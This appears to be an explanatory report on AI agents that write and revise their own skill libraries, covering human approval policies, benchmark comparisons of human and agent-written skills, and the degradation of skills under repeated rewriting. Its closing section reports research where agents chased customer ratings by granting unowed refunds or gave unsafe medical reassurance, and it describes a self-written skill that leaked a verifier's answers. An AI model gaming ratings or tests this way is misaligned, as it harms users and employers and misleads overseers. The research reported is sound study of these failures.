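| OpenClaw, personal library (10 Sep 2026) | Skills that belong to one person | That person, through the agent | Goes live after validation and a scan | No draft stage | Publish a corrected version |
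| Hermes Agent (24 Oct 2026) | Procedures | Agent, or a user who asks | Takes effect at once | Only with approval switched on | Reset skills that ship with Hermes; edit or delete others |
| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md (24 Nov 2026) | Project instructions | People, with suggestions from Claude | A person writes or requests the edit | The audit lists its proposed edits | Version control |
| Claude Code, auto memory (since 26 Feb 2026) | Claude's notes on one project | Claude | Takes effect at once | Users can open the files | Edit or delete the files |
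| GitHub Copilot, repository facts (Jan to May 2026, and undated pages) | Facts with references to code | Copilot | Captures facts as it works; checks the code before use | Prompt shows who will see the entry | Repository owner deletes the fact |
| Langdock, shared skills (22 Nov 2026) | Instructions and files | People | Owner shares; reviewers look later | Reviewers see the current text | Ask the owner |

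In OpenClaw and Hermes, people who want to read an agent's edit before it takes effect have to turn that option on. Those who leave it off rely on the agent's judgement and on spotting any mistakes themselves later.

### A named person for each decision

The strictest alternative is to require a person to decide on every change that matters. Ao, Fang and Xu (2026) defend this in *RecSys Factory* for a platform at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where agents help run the systems that choose which offers customers see. When a model's training job fails, another model reads the logs and drafts a diagnosis and a fix, such as giving the job more memory. It sends both to an operator as a card in the company's chat system. The operator can approve the fix, reject it or supply a different one, and the job does not restart until someone has decided.

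Ao and colleagues reject asking a person only when the model has low confidence, calling the idea "superficially attractive but wrong for our setting". Every fix changes infrastructure that other teams share, so if something later goes wrong in production, the company must be able to find out who approved which change, when, and on which ticket. An incident caused by a fix made without asking a person could not be traced to a particular approval, which they consider unacceptable when millions of yuan in weekly revenue depend on the system. Their platform uses the model's confidence score only to make the process stricter. When the score is below 0.4, the approve button stops working and the operator has to write the fix.

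Part of this argument applies to any good log. An investigator could trace a wrong refund to an edit using OpenClaw's change feed, which records who changed which skill, when and why, or Zep's links from skills to evidence. Approval adds a person who accepted that edit and has to answer for it. With automatic admission, the investigator can trace the acceptance only to software or to whoever chose the setting months before. A company whose auditors want a named person responsible for each change to its refund rules has a good reason to require approval, but one that only wants to find and reverse bad edits could manage with the log.

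Ao and colleagues also give a reason about the quality of decisions. They saw model diagnoses that made sense on their own terms but broke business rules the agent couldn't see. They also saw operators decide for reasons not written into any skill, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. The receipt check could easily be such a case, if the reason for it is an agreement with the auditors that exists only in someone's inbox. A company can and should write down more of its reasons, but it would have to know in advance which ones an agent would need.

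The pilot of the platform's approval cards lasted eight days and covered two test accounts and 16 runs. Nine runs finished successfully, three ended in the training stage and one was still waiting for a decision when the pilot closed. That is too few to estimate how often operators approve a fix or how long they take, as Ao and colleagues acknowledge. They also had the impression that campaign managers treat the model's suggestion as authoritative, whereas engineers treat it as a hypothesis to edit. If that holds up, the card will reliably record who approved a fix, but in some cases that person will have exercised little judgement.

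The cards also cover fixes to training jobs, not edits to skills. The rule for the platform's written knowledge is looser. A program that uses no language model collects 400 warnings from 32 documents that people wrote, and agents consult the warnings when they plan. When someone added a skill for a new line of business, 12 more warnings entered the store without a separate decision on each. The looser rule is easier to defend because people wrote all of this text. The argument from shared infrastructure would be at least as strong for a shared library that agents write themselves.

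Ao and colleagues concede that approval takes time. They estimate that keeping the platform's processes running takes 40 to 80 hours of review a month, and they warn that relying too heavily on the human step would destroy the efficiency the platform is meant to provide. They can imagine more automatic approval once the model's confidence scores become more reliable, but they rule out removing the card entirely.

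### Automatic admission and the limits of attention

Supporters of automatic admission point to the time that human review takes. Without automatic admission, according to CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, a user has to stop work, decide what is worth saving, ask for a skill, review it and keep the library in order. This gets harder as the library grows, because some skills go out of date and others overlap. The invented company might have 200 background reviews a day. If only one in five produced an edit and each edit took three minutes to read, the refund manager would spend two hours a day on the queue. Few managers would keep that up, and each postponed decision would leave agents working from an old or faulty skill.

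A second argument is that results are better evidence than a reader's opinion. A person who only reads a proposed procedure has to guess whether it will help, while a system can try it and count the successes, as SkillOS does when it trains its curator. Ao and colleagues describe another automatic check in AgentX, an agent that the video company Kuaishou uses to improve its recommendations. AgentX adds a lesson to its playbook only if the lesson scores high enough on eight measures of quality and passes a review that looks for faults.

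A text file is easy to restore. If a bad edit wastes at most ten minutes of an agent's work before someone undoes it, reading every edit in advance is not worth the time. This is the strongest argument for OpenClaw's current default, at least for personal procedures like sorting an inbox. It is much weaker for refunds, because restoring the file does not recover money already paid out.

The products with automatic defaults allow for this in their own guidance. Nous Research offers approval to people whose models learn the wrong lessons. ClawDocs recommends reviewing saved skills from time to time, especially when an agent handles email, money or a computer's command line. In May, OpenClaw went further and warned against automatic writes if the workspace contained sensitive procedures, if the agent worked on untrusted input or often read hostile web pages and emails, if a broad team shared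 the skills, or if the operator was still adjusting the prompts and the scanner. The company's refund library is sensitive and shared, so it would meet at least two of those conditions.

### Sending only some changes to a person

A third approach is to admit most changes automatically and send the rest to a person. With a few changes, OpenClaw's list from May could serve as a policy for this. OpenClaw applied the list to whole workspaces, but a company could apply similar tests to each proposal, as Zep's customers can with its approval rule for certain tools. NOVA, another Tencent system that Ao and colleagues describe, sorts tasks into four levels of difficulty. It runs the lower two automatically and uses a "Copilot" mode for the upper two.

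Systems can also use an agent's track record to decide which changes need a person's approval. In May, OpenClaw recommended that users start with pending proposals and switch to automatic writes only after seeing what kind of skills the agent proposed in their workspace. The refund manager would need a separate record for each kind of change, because a good record on spelling and formatting would be weak evidence of how the agent handles rules on money.

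The difficulty is choosing what to sort by, and the receipt proposal shows how much depends on it:

| Sorting rule | How the receipt proposal looks | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | One short step disappears | Automatic |
| The agent's confidence | Forty clean refunds in a row | Automatic |
| Tools the skill uses | It pays out money | To a person |
| Who is affected | Every agent that handles refunds | To a person |

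Size and confidence are easy to measure, but neither is much of a guide to what happens if the edit is wrong. A model can be confident because it has never seen the auditors' agreement, which is close to the reason Ao and colleagues give for rejecting confidence as the test. Sorting by consequence handles this case better, but it requires someone to decide beforehand which tools and user groups count as high risk, and to revise that list when the business changes.

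People who favour sorting have to accept that it will let some bad changes through unread and send some harmless ones to a busy reviewer. They also have to deal with changes that become more serious after they are admitted. A clerk might keep a personal skill that skips receipts on small orders, which affects only her own work, and then share it with colleagues. In OpenClaw's personal library, as of September, sharing a skill let the team use it, and only transferring its ownership required an administrator. The shortcut could spread through the whole refund team before an administrator had to act.

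## Do skills written by people work better than skills written by agents?

In experiments from 2026, skills written by people worked clearly better than skills that agents wrote in one attempt, without finding out whether they worked. Agents that could test and revise their drafts sometimes wrote better skills than people did, but they had practised on the same tasks used in the final test, or on closely related ones.

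### What curated skills add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons, *SkillsBench*. They used 87 tasks from eight fields, including software, finance and natural science. They estimate that 81 of these would take a specialist an hour or more. Each task has one or more curated skills, which people who know the field wrote or selected. Each also has a verifier, a program that checks the finished work and returns pass or fail.

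Every agent attempted each task three times without skills and three times with them, each time in a fresh copy of the same environment. The instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find them by their names and descriptions. The 18 combinations of model and harness produced 9,396 runs in total.

Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. All 18 combinations improved, but the gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues also express the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

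g = (p(skills) − p(none)) / (1 − p(none))

Here p is the pass rate as a fraction. The average g over the 18 combinations is 25.5 per cent, so the skills removed about a quarter of the failures.

The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and software, at 9.7 and 11.6 points. Li and colleagues think models already learn more about those two fields in training. In one task, agents had to analyse the holdings that hedge funds report to the US financial regulator. No agent passed without skills, but agents passed 68.5 per cent of the time when they had a skill that explained where to find the filings, how to read them and how to compare two quarters.

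Human authorship did not guarantee a useful skill. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the curated skills than without them. Li and colleagues found that these skills tended to prescribe one "correct" method, often a heavy one, with no guidance on when to use something simpler. Very long skills also helped little. Scores rose by an average of only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest skills, compared with about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length skills.

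These figures come from good skills on tasks that suit them. Li and colleagues took the benchmark's skills from the best quarter of those they found. These skills average 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. They also required every task to be much easier with skills than without. A company that writes ordinary skills for whatever work it has will probably gain less.

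### Skills that an agent writes once

Li and colleagues also let three agents write skills for themselves. One session received the task's instructions and files, together with Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills. It had to produce a skill without solving the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill to help it.

| Agent | No skills | Own skills | Curated skills |
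|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills, by 8.1 to 11.5 points. At most 8 of each agent's 261 runs with self-generated skills were missing, too few to account for the drop.

To find out why, Li and colleagues read the records of runs with unusually large differences between the conditions. In ten of the twelve audited runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned the skill written in the earlier session.

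In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one trial, and writing the skill could keep the task from being finished. One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene. The writing session produced a correct file in a temporary folder, but its instructions were not to solve the task, and the run ended while the session was still saving the skill.

When agents did use their own skills, they could repeat mistakes written into them. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent's skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a thousandfold conversion. In two runs, the agent followed it without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres. But ten days after the runs, a change to the verifier made it accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task's instructions may have been less clear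 than the curated skill suggested.

The clearest success for an agent's own skill is weak evidence too. On a task about a web page whose layout jumped around, one agent passed every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. The agent's skill named the faulty components of that page and listed the identifiers that the verifier would look for. Li and colleagues treat this as a leaked answer, since the skill would be little use on any other page.

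The audit covers only a handful of runs, chosen because they were extreme, so it cannot show how common each fault was. It also doesn't fully explain why Codex and Gemini CLI both fell by more than 11 points. An agent that never opens its skill should do about as well as an agent without one, so unread skills explain why these agents gained nothing, but something else probably lowered their scores.

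Agents that do read their own skills don't necessarily benefit either. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested nine models on investment tasks such as building a portfolio, finding its risks and analysing company accounts. In one condition, the agent wrote up to three short skills at the start of a task and then reloaded them, which it did in 97.7 per cent of runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with the agent's own and 0.528 with curated ones, excluding one model that scored zero throughout. The agents' own skills made almost no difference to the score, although they doubled the typical amount of text the model had to process.

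The curated skills in this study did better partly because their packages included tested scripts and financial tools that agents in the other two conditions did not have, so authorship does not explain the whole lead. On a basic portfolio calculation, the curated package raised the score from 0.247 to 0.719. It did not raise the score for extracting standard figures from company filings, which agents could already do. Bek and colleagues were therefore comparing a written procedure plus a working calculator with a written procedure alone.

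### Drafts that an agent can test and revise

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks. All of the agents in the study used Codex with the model GPT-6 Luna.

| Source of the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Written once by the agent | 42.9% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
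| Skill∞, original procedure | 55.9% |
| Skill∞, revised procedure | 60.7% |

Skill∞ starts with a template containing only general advice. An agent uses it to attempt practice tasks, and a second agent, the optimiser, reads the records of these attempts to find what went wrong. The optimiser writes one or two new versions, each with a prediction of what will improve and a result that would disprove it. The system scores each version, and a separate model session reviews it. The optimiser then selects the version to continue from. It can produce at most four new versions of each skill.

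The optimiser's procedure is itself a skill, which the system had already revised in the same way. That revision accounts for the difference between the last two rows. The original procedure kept 83 per cent of new versions that tied with the old one. The revised procedure accepts a tie only if the record shows progress on the fault that the change was meant to fix, and it kept 54 per cent.

Skill∞'s lead over curated skills is 4.3 points, or between three and four tasks out of 83. Tao and colleagues found a similar lead when they changed the model (5.3 points) or the harness (3.6 points), so chance is a less likely explanation. But the curated skills, which people wrote, still did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. In cybersecurity, agents passed 68.6 per cent of the time with curated skills and 51.4 per cent with those from Skill∞.

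The two kinds of skill also helped with different tasks. On tasks that the agent never passed alone but passed at least 40 per cent of the time with curated skills, it passed only 29.2 per cent of the time with Skill∞. On the 19 tasks that it never passed alone or with curated skills, it passed 30.5 per cent of the time with Skill∞. Part of this contrast comes from sorting the tasks by the agent's results with curated skills. Even so, it suggests that a company could gain by letting an optimiser revise a skill that an expert drafted, which Tao and colleagues did not try.

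Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger lead in *CoEvoSkills*. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 85 SkillsBench tasks. It passed 30.6 per cent of them without skills, 53.5 per cent with curated skills and 71.1 per cent with skills from their system.

In CoEvoSkills, one model session writes a skill and uses it to attempt the task. Another session, which cannot see the skill or the first session's reasoning, writes tests for the output and explains any failures. Once the output passes these tests, the task's real verifier checks a fresh run, and the first session receives only a pass or fail result. If the run fails, the second session makes its tests stricter and the cycle repeats, with up to five checks by the real verifier.

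One task was to find the orbital period of a planet from changes in a star's brightness. The agent's second version passed all 15 model-written tests but failed one of the verifier's four checks. After a third version also failed, the agent switched to a more realistic model of a planet crossing a star and passed. The final skill had 64 lines of instructions and 142 lines of code. The five curated skills for this task had 1,096 lines of text and no code. They listed three methods to choose from, with no recommendation.

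Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can write better skills than people because human procedures do not match the way models work. The planet example fits that view, since the agent's skill is shorter, with the choice already made and the code supplied. But the agent also had several rounds of results from the task, while the people who wrote the curated skills did not know how the verifier would respond. An expert with the same results might also have replaced the advice with a script.

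Later data do not support another part of their argument. Zhang and colleagues found that curated skills made Claude worse at natural science, and they treat this as evidence of a mismatch between human procedures and models. Li and colleagues found that natural science had the largest gain of any field across 18 combinations, and Tao and colleagues found a gain of 17 points in natural science. The studies group their tasks somewhat differently, but a general mismatch should have appeared in all of them.

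In a third study with revised drafts, human-written skills still scored higher. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, developed at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, that turns its own attempts at tasks into skills. The agent first tries a task without help. If the attempt produces something usable, the agent writes a skill from the record, checks it with tests or a trial run, and repairs it if the check fails. On 75 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-5.5, the agent scored 46.95 per cent without skills, 53.42 per cent with its own and 59.67 per cent with human-written ones.

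The agent produced a usable skill for only 47 of the 75 tasks, and Lin and colleagues scored the other 28 as zero. On those 47 tasks, the agent's skills did better than the human-written ones (85.24 per cent compared with 81.17 per cent). Lin and colleagues conclude that the main problem is coverage, meaning the share of tasks for which the agent produces a usable skill.

Without skills, the agent averaged 74.92 per cent on the 47 tasks and 46.95 per cent on all 75, which means it scored nothing on the other 28. The same calculation gives an average of about 24 per cent on those 28 tasks with human skills. The agent could improve on work it could already do, but only the human skills helped on tasks where it had no success to learn from. Similarly, most of the benefit from Zep's skills came on tasks that the stronger model had already solved.

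The gap was wider on SkillLearnBench, a separate set of 100 problems based on 20 kinds of task. The ByteDance agent solved 43 per cent of the problems without skills, 48 per cent with its own skills and 72 per cent with skills written by people.

### How close was the practice to the test?

A skill can raise a test score by teaching a general method or by recording what one task requires. The difference matters most when the agent practises on the same task it is later tested on. The studies differ a good deal in whether the agent did this and in how much it learned about its mistakes. They also use different models and task sets, so the pass rates can be compared only within a row.

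| Study | What the agent learned before its final version | What it practised on | None / curated / agent's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Codex | Nothing about results | Saw the test task, but had orders not to solve it | 46.8 / 66.5 / 35.5% |
| Bek and colleagues | Nothing about results | Wrote the skill at the start of the test task | 36.6 / 52.8 / 37.1% of full marks |
| Tao and colleagues | Scores, full records, and the tests and solutions of practice tasks | Separate practice tasks for each skill | 45.5 / 56.4 / 60.7% |
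| Zhang and colleagues | Model-written tests, and pass or fail from the real verifier | The test task itself | 30.6 / 53.5 / 71.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | The record of an earlier attempt, and its own checks | The test task itself | 47.0 / 59.7 / 53.4% |

CoEvoSkills had the closest match between practice and test. Its agent writes a separate skill for each task and revises it until that task's hidden verifier accepts the result or the attempts run out. The final score comes from new runs of the same tasks. Skills for 75 of the 85 tasks (88 per cent) passed the verifier during practice, but the final pass rate was 71.1 per cent, so some skills that had passed once failed when an agent used them again.

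Zhang and colleagues show that their skills also help other models. Mistral Large 3, for example, rose from 4.9 to 43.1 per cent with skills that Opus wrote, so the skills probably do not contain tricks that only Opus can follow. But the other models attempted the same 85 tasks, so the result does not show that a skill would help with a different star or a different set of accounts.

Skill∞ keeps practice and test tasks apart, but it still has a large advantage over people who write skills for real work, because they seldom have worked solutions to nearly the same problem. It writes one skill for each of the 83 test tasks, using practice tasks from a published dataset. Its instructions tell the optimiser to read the practice tasks' tests, and the optimiser may also inspect their reference solutions. In one example from the paper, the optimiser learned from the practice task's solution how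 to assign the parts of a 3D scene to files. With the resulting skill, the agent passed all five attempts at a test task that also required exporting the parts of a 3D scene.

A close fit can be useful. The invented company handles the same kind of refund every day, and a skill that suits only its own payment system would serve it well. But each refund has a new customer and a new receipt, so the company would need to test the skill on refunds that the agent had not seen while writing it. Zhang and Lin did not do this kind of test with their SkillsBench tasks.

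The studies agree more than their main findings suggest. Skills that an agent wrote in one attempt did not help in any of the three benchmark comparisons by Li, Bek and Tao, and Zhang and colleagues found only a slight gain, from 30.6 to 32.0 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. The better results came from agents that could compare a draft skill with what happened when they used it.

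More rounds of revision are not enough by themselves. Zhang and colleagues also had an agent draft, test and refine its skill at least three times without the real verifier, and it reached only 34.1 per cent. When they removed the model-written tests and gave the skill writer only a pass or fail result from the real verifier, it reached 41.1 per cent. An agent that read the task's background documents and wrote no skill did about as well, at 42.4 per cent. These last two figures come from single runs, but they fit Wei and colleagues' finding that a model learns more from detailed error messages than from a pass or fail result alone. Repeated rewriting without outside feedback can even damage a working store.

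The background documents also complicate the comparison with human authors, because they raised the pass rate by almost 12 points before the agent had written anything. CoEvoSkills started with these documents and the agent without skills did not, so the full 40.5-point gain is not due to revision alone.

### Skills from a large collection

In most of these experiments, the agent received a few skills that suited its task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made it search for them. They gathered 34,198 skills from public software projects and tested three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, making the search harder at each step. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

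| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, and the agent decides | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with unsuitable ones | 43.5% |
| Search of the whole collection, including the curated skills | 40.1% |
| Search of the collection without the curated skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Removing the curated skills from the collection cut the gain from 20 points to 3. The weaker models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than with no skills. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models spent effort on unhelpful instructions that Claude was better at ignoring.

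Much of the loss occurred while the right skills were still available. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all the curated skills for a task in only 49 per cent of runs, and in 31 per cent when unsuitable skills were mixed in. A well-written skill doesn't help if its description doesn't lead the agent to open it. Many of the self-generated skills that Li and colleagues audited had the same problem.

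Liu and colleagues also object that the curated skills fit their tasks too closely. One task is to find the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. Its three skills give the service for downloading water levels, the address of the flood thresholds, and code for counting the days. Together they nearly solve the task. Li and colleagues had screened their skills for task-specific file names, numbers and expected outputs, but this kind of screen can miss a set of skills that together describe the whole solution.

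Agents that practise on the test task have an unfair advantage over people, and people who supply skills for a known kind of task have an unfair advantage over an agent that must search a public collection. The study by Liu and colleagues shows how much of the benefit of skills depends on having one that fits the task. It does not compare human and agent authors, because the researchers selected skills by licence, format and duplication, not by who wrote them.

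An agent can recover some of the loss by adapting the skills it finds. Liu and colleagues let the agent explore the task with the skills it had retrieved and then rewrite them to fit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for which nobody had prepared skills, retrieval and rewriting together raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent. On SkillsBench, rewriting helped most when the retrieved skills were already relevant. A company with a few sound procedures of its own may therefore gain more from adapting them than from adding thousands of public ones.

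### Writing a skill and approving it

These experiments vary who wrote the skill, and sometimes how much feedback the author received, but none has a person decide whether an agent's draft may enter the library. The reviewer in Skill∞ is another session of a language model.

If the curated skills in SkillsBench do better than the self-generated ones, the benefit could come from people writing the skills, selecting them, reviewing them or all three. People wrote or selected the curated skills, and the maintainers spent at least half an hour reviewing each submission that had passed the automatic checks. No person wrote or reviewed the agents' skills.

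| | A person approves it | No person approves it |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | Curated skills in SkillsBench | A clerk's shortcut that she shares at once |
| An agent writes it | Not tested in these studies | The agents' own skills in all of these studies |

An experiment could separate the effect of who writes a skill from the effect of human review. Agents would first draft a set of skills. One group of agents would then use all the drafts, and another would use only those that a person had approved. Both groups would work on tasks that neither the writers nor the reviewers had seen. Repeating the test with drafts by people would show whether review helps human authors just as much. The researchers would also have to count the good drafts that reviewers rejected and measure how long reviewing took.

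The drafts in these studies suggest that human approval could help in some cases and do harm in others. The skill that listed one web page's faulty components passed every attempt, so an automatic test would have admitted it. A person who asked whether it would help with the next page would probably have sent it back. But an astronomer might have rejected the short skill for finding planets because it prescribes only one of three well-known methods, even though a fresh agent that used it passed the task in all five runs.

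Tao and colleagues recommend that people review an optimised skill before use, checking what it does and when agents will use it, because it can contain scripts that an agent may run with access to its tools and without asking the user. They did not test this review, so no person had approved the optimised skills that scored 4.3 points higher than curated ones.

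## What goes wrong when agents change their stores unchecked?

An agent can damage its own store even when nobody is attacking it and each edit looks like an improvement. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, skills lost the details that had made them useful, and agents drew lessons from past work that led them to act against the interests of their users or employers. The danger grows when the store also accepts text or code from strangers.

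### Thirty rounds of improvement

A company might let a model rewrite a skill because the skill is too long, out of date or written for another model, often without a test to show whether the new version is better. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how skills change under these conditions in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They gave six models a set of expert skills, each with a one-sentence description of its topic, and told the models to find problems and improve the text. The models saw no tasks, test results or opinions on their work. Each model kept revising its own latest version, for thirty rounds in all, and an agent built on the same model used the resulting skills.

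The skills came from three benchmarks. On the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, the agent worked through many steps and opened the skill when it judged the skill relevant. The models rewrote only the main document, not the scripts or reference files. On LogicBench (760 logic questions) and MedCalc-Bench (1,100 medical calculations based on patient notes), the model had the whole skill in its prompt and answered in a single call.

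| Benchmark | Original skill | After 30 rewrites | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | Not measured |
| LogicBench | 86.2% | 71.4% | About 71% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7% | 78.7% | 81.1% |

On the two question sets, thirty rewrites erased nearly everything the expert had contributed. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate was 7.1 points below its starting level after the first rewrite, 10.9 below after the fifth and 14.6 below after the thirtieth. MiMo-V2.5-Pro gained 2.3 points, or two tasks, from its first rewrite, but it was also well below its starting level by the thirtieth. The final losses ranged from 10.3 to 23.0 points.

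Most of these figures come from one run per task, so small differences between rounds mean little. The evidence for the overall decline is much stronger. GPT-5.6-Luna attempted every SkillsBench task at least sixteen times with the original skills and sixteen times with the final rewrites. The rewrites did worse in all sixteen complete evaluations, averaging 26.7 per cent against 39.9 per cent for the original skills.

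A side experiment more closely resembles the invented company's situation. Two models rewrote the policies that guide customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, then worked under the new versions on 164 tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate fell from 64.0 per cent with the original policies to 25.6 per cent with the rewritten ones, and GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 72.6 to 18.9 per cent.

Thirty compulsory rewrites are harsher than OpenClaw's background reviews, which draw on a conversation and may leave a skill unchanged. But the first rewrite caused about half of the eventual loss on SkillsBench, and a company may well ask for just one rewrite, to shorten its skills or adapt them to a new model.

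### What a model would have written by itself

Guo and colleagues trace the loss to what each model already tends to write about a topic, which they call the model's prior. To measure it, they had each model write ten skills from the one-sentence description and a target length, without seeing the expert's text.

They also split each expert skill into items, such as a list entry, a paragraph or a block of code, which gave 6,605 items for the SkillsBench skills. A judge model compared every item with the ten self-written skills and counted how many stated the same thing. The count ranges from 0, if the model never came up with the item by itself, to 10, if it always did. The judge then checked which items remained in the rewritten skills. An item had to keep its full meaning, so a firm rule that had become a suggestion counted as lost.

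On average across the models and benchmarks, 23.1 per cent of items with a count of 0 survived thirty rounds, compared with 84.2 per cent of items with a count of 10. The rare items also seldom came back once lost. Of those that disappeared in the first SkillsBench rewrite, 6 per cent were present again at the end, compared with 30 per cent of other lost items.

Ten attempts could miss something that a model writes only occasionally, so GPT-5.6-Luna wrote thirty more skills for each SkillsBench topic. Items found in none of the original ten attempts appeared in 1.1 per cent of the new texts, while items found in all ten appeared in 95.1 per cent. Two other judge models also found that rare items disappeared far more often than the rest. However, the judges did not have to assess whether a change was an improvement, so some of the lost items may have been worth removing.

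At the invented company, the receipt check would probably survive this kind of rewriting, because any model asked for a refund routine would include one. A line such as "receipts from the airport shop still carry the old company name; accept them" would be much more likely to be lost, because no model could produce it from general knowledge, and a model tidying the text may treat it as clutter.

Giving the job to a different model offers little protection. On average, 82 per cent of the SkillsBench items that one model never wrote by itself were also missing from all ten of another model's attempts, compared with the 48 per cent expected if the models' omissions were unrelated. GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol both did worse with each other's final rewrites than with the original skills.

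Measuring how much the text has changed does not give a reliable warning either. Guo and colleagues calculated the distance between a skill and the model's own attempts:

D = (average distance from the skill to the ten self-written skills) / (average distance between two self-written skills)

The distances compare the words in two texts and give more weight to distinctive ones, such as commands and file names. At D = 1, a skill is as close to the model's own attempts as those attempts are to one another. Average D began at 1.37, fell to 1.19 after five rounds and then barely moved, ending at 1.22. But pass rates kept falling, so a manager who watched only D would have wrongly thought the skills had stabilized.

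### Restoring the lost items

Skills that have lost their rare items might fail for another reason, such as a muddled structure. To test this, Guo and colleagues took the skills from round thirty, removed the weakened or altered versions of lost items, and put back the expert's original wording. In one version of the skills, they restored only the items that the model never wrote by itself. In a second, they restored only the other lost items, and in a third, they restored all of them.

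| Benchmark | Original | Round 30 | Other lost items restored | Never-written items restored | All restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| LogicBench | 86.2% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the never-written items recovered 8.8 points, and restoring the other items recovered 4.4. The gain per item was about the same, because the models had lost more of the never-written items and so got more of them back. Going by the study's counts and loss rates, roughly 2,550 never-written items were restored per model, compared with 1,430 of the others.

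In a separate experiment, the researchers controlled for the amount of text by deleting just under a quarter of the main text of the original SkillsBench skills in two different ways. Removing only never-written items lowered the average pass rate of two models by 4.6 points, while removing the same number of words from the remaining items raised it by 0.6 points. This supports the claim that the rare items matter more, although 4.6 points is only four tasks out of 87, and each model ran each version once.

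The result was clearer for the customer-service policies, where restoring the rules that had never been written down raised GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 25.6 to 48.2 per cent and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 18.9 to 37.8 per cent. Restoring the other lost rules barely changed either model's score. Losing specific knowledge therefore explains much of the damage, but even after every lost item was restored, the SkillsBench skills were still 4.4 points worse than the originals.

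### Marking a skill instead of rewriting it

Guo and colleagues use the same comparison in SkillDiff, which leaves every word of the expert's text in place. The model writes its ten attempts, the judge finds the items missing from all ten, and SkillDiff marks each one in the original with a bold tag. It also adds a note below the title to ask the agent to include the tagged procedures, settings and exceptions in its plan as written. Deleting the tags and the note restores the original file exactly.

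On SkillsBench, all six models did better with the tags, by 4.8 points on average. The gains ranged from 1.1 points, equivalent to one task, to 12.6 points for GPT-5.6-Luna. Without that model, the average would be 3.2. The study compared tagged skills with untagged ones but did not test the tags on other items, so part of the gain could come from telling the agent to follow the skill closely.

The tags could also help a person who reviews edits, because they show which lines a model is unlikely to reconstruct once they are deleted. A company could let agents rewrite the rest of a skill but require approval for any change to a tagged line. Guo and colleagues suggest protecting tagged lines during rewrites but have not tested this. The tags would not show whether a line is true. A model is also unlikely to reconstruct last year's returns deadline or an expert's typing error, so a rule that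 protected every unusual line would preserve those too.

### Lessons that follow the ratings

In the rewriting experiments, the agents had no experience to learn from. Learning from experience brings a different problem, because an agent can pick up the wrong lesson from a task that appeared to go well. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour. They write one step of self-improvement as

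θ(i+1) = f(θ(i), τ(i), r(i))

θ stands for the parts of the agent that can change, which are its model, memory, tools and workflow. τ is the record of the latest task, and r is the feedback on that task. The function f turns these into the next version of the agent. The formula does not require r to measure whether the agent did the right thing. If r is a customer's rating, the memory will shift towards whatever customers rate highly.

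Shao and colleagues observed this in a simulated customer-service agent. One language model played the agent for 100 rounds and, in separate roles, wrote the customers' requests and scored the answers. The agent's memory kept its past actions and their scores. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, so a manager who inspected it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The agent then suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

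The invented company's forty refunds without a complaint have a similar weakness. The lack of complaints is also a kind of rating, and customers seldom complain about getting a refund they weren't owed. The company could record whether each refund was owed, but someone would have to work that out, and the company would get the answer much later than the customer's opinion.

To test more models, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a new request and six past episodes, three of them successful. In one customer-service prompt, "successful" meant a satisfaction score of at least 90. None of the seven models acted unsafely without the memories, but with them, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60 per cent of cases, choosing actions that had worked well in the past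 but harmed the user or the company. In one medical case, the agent only reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

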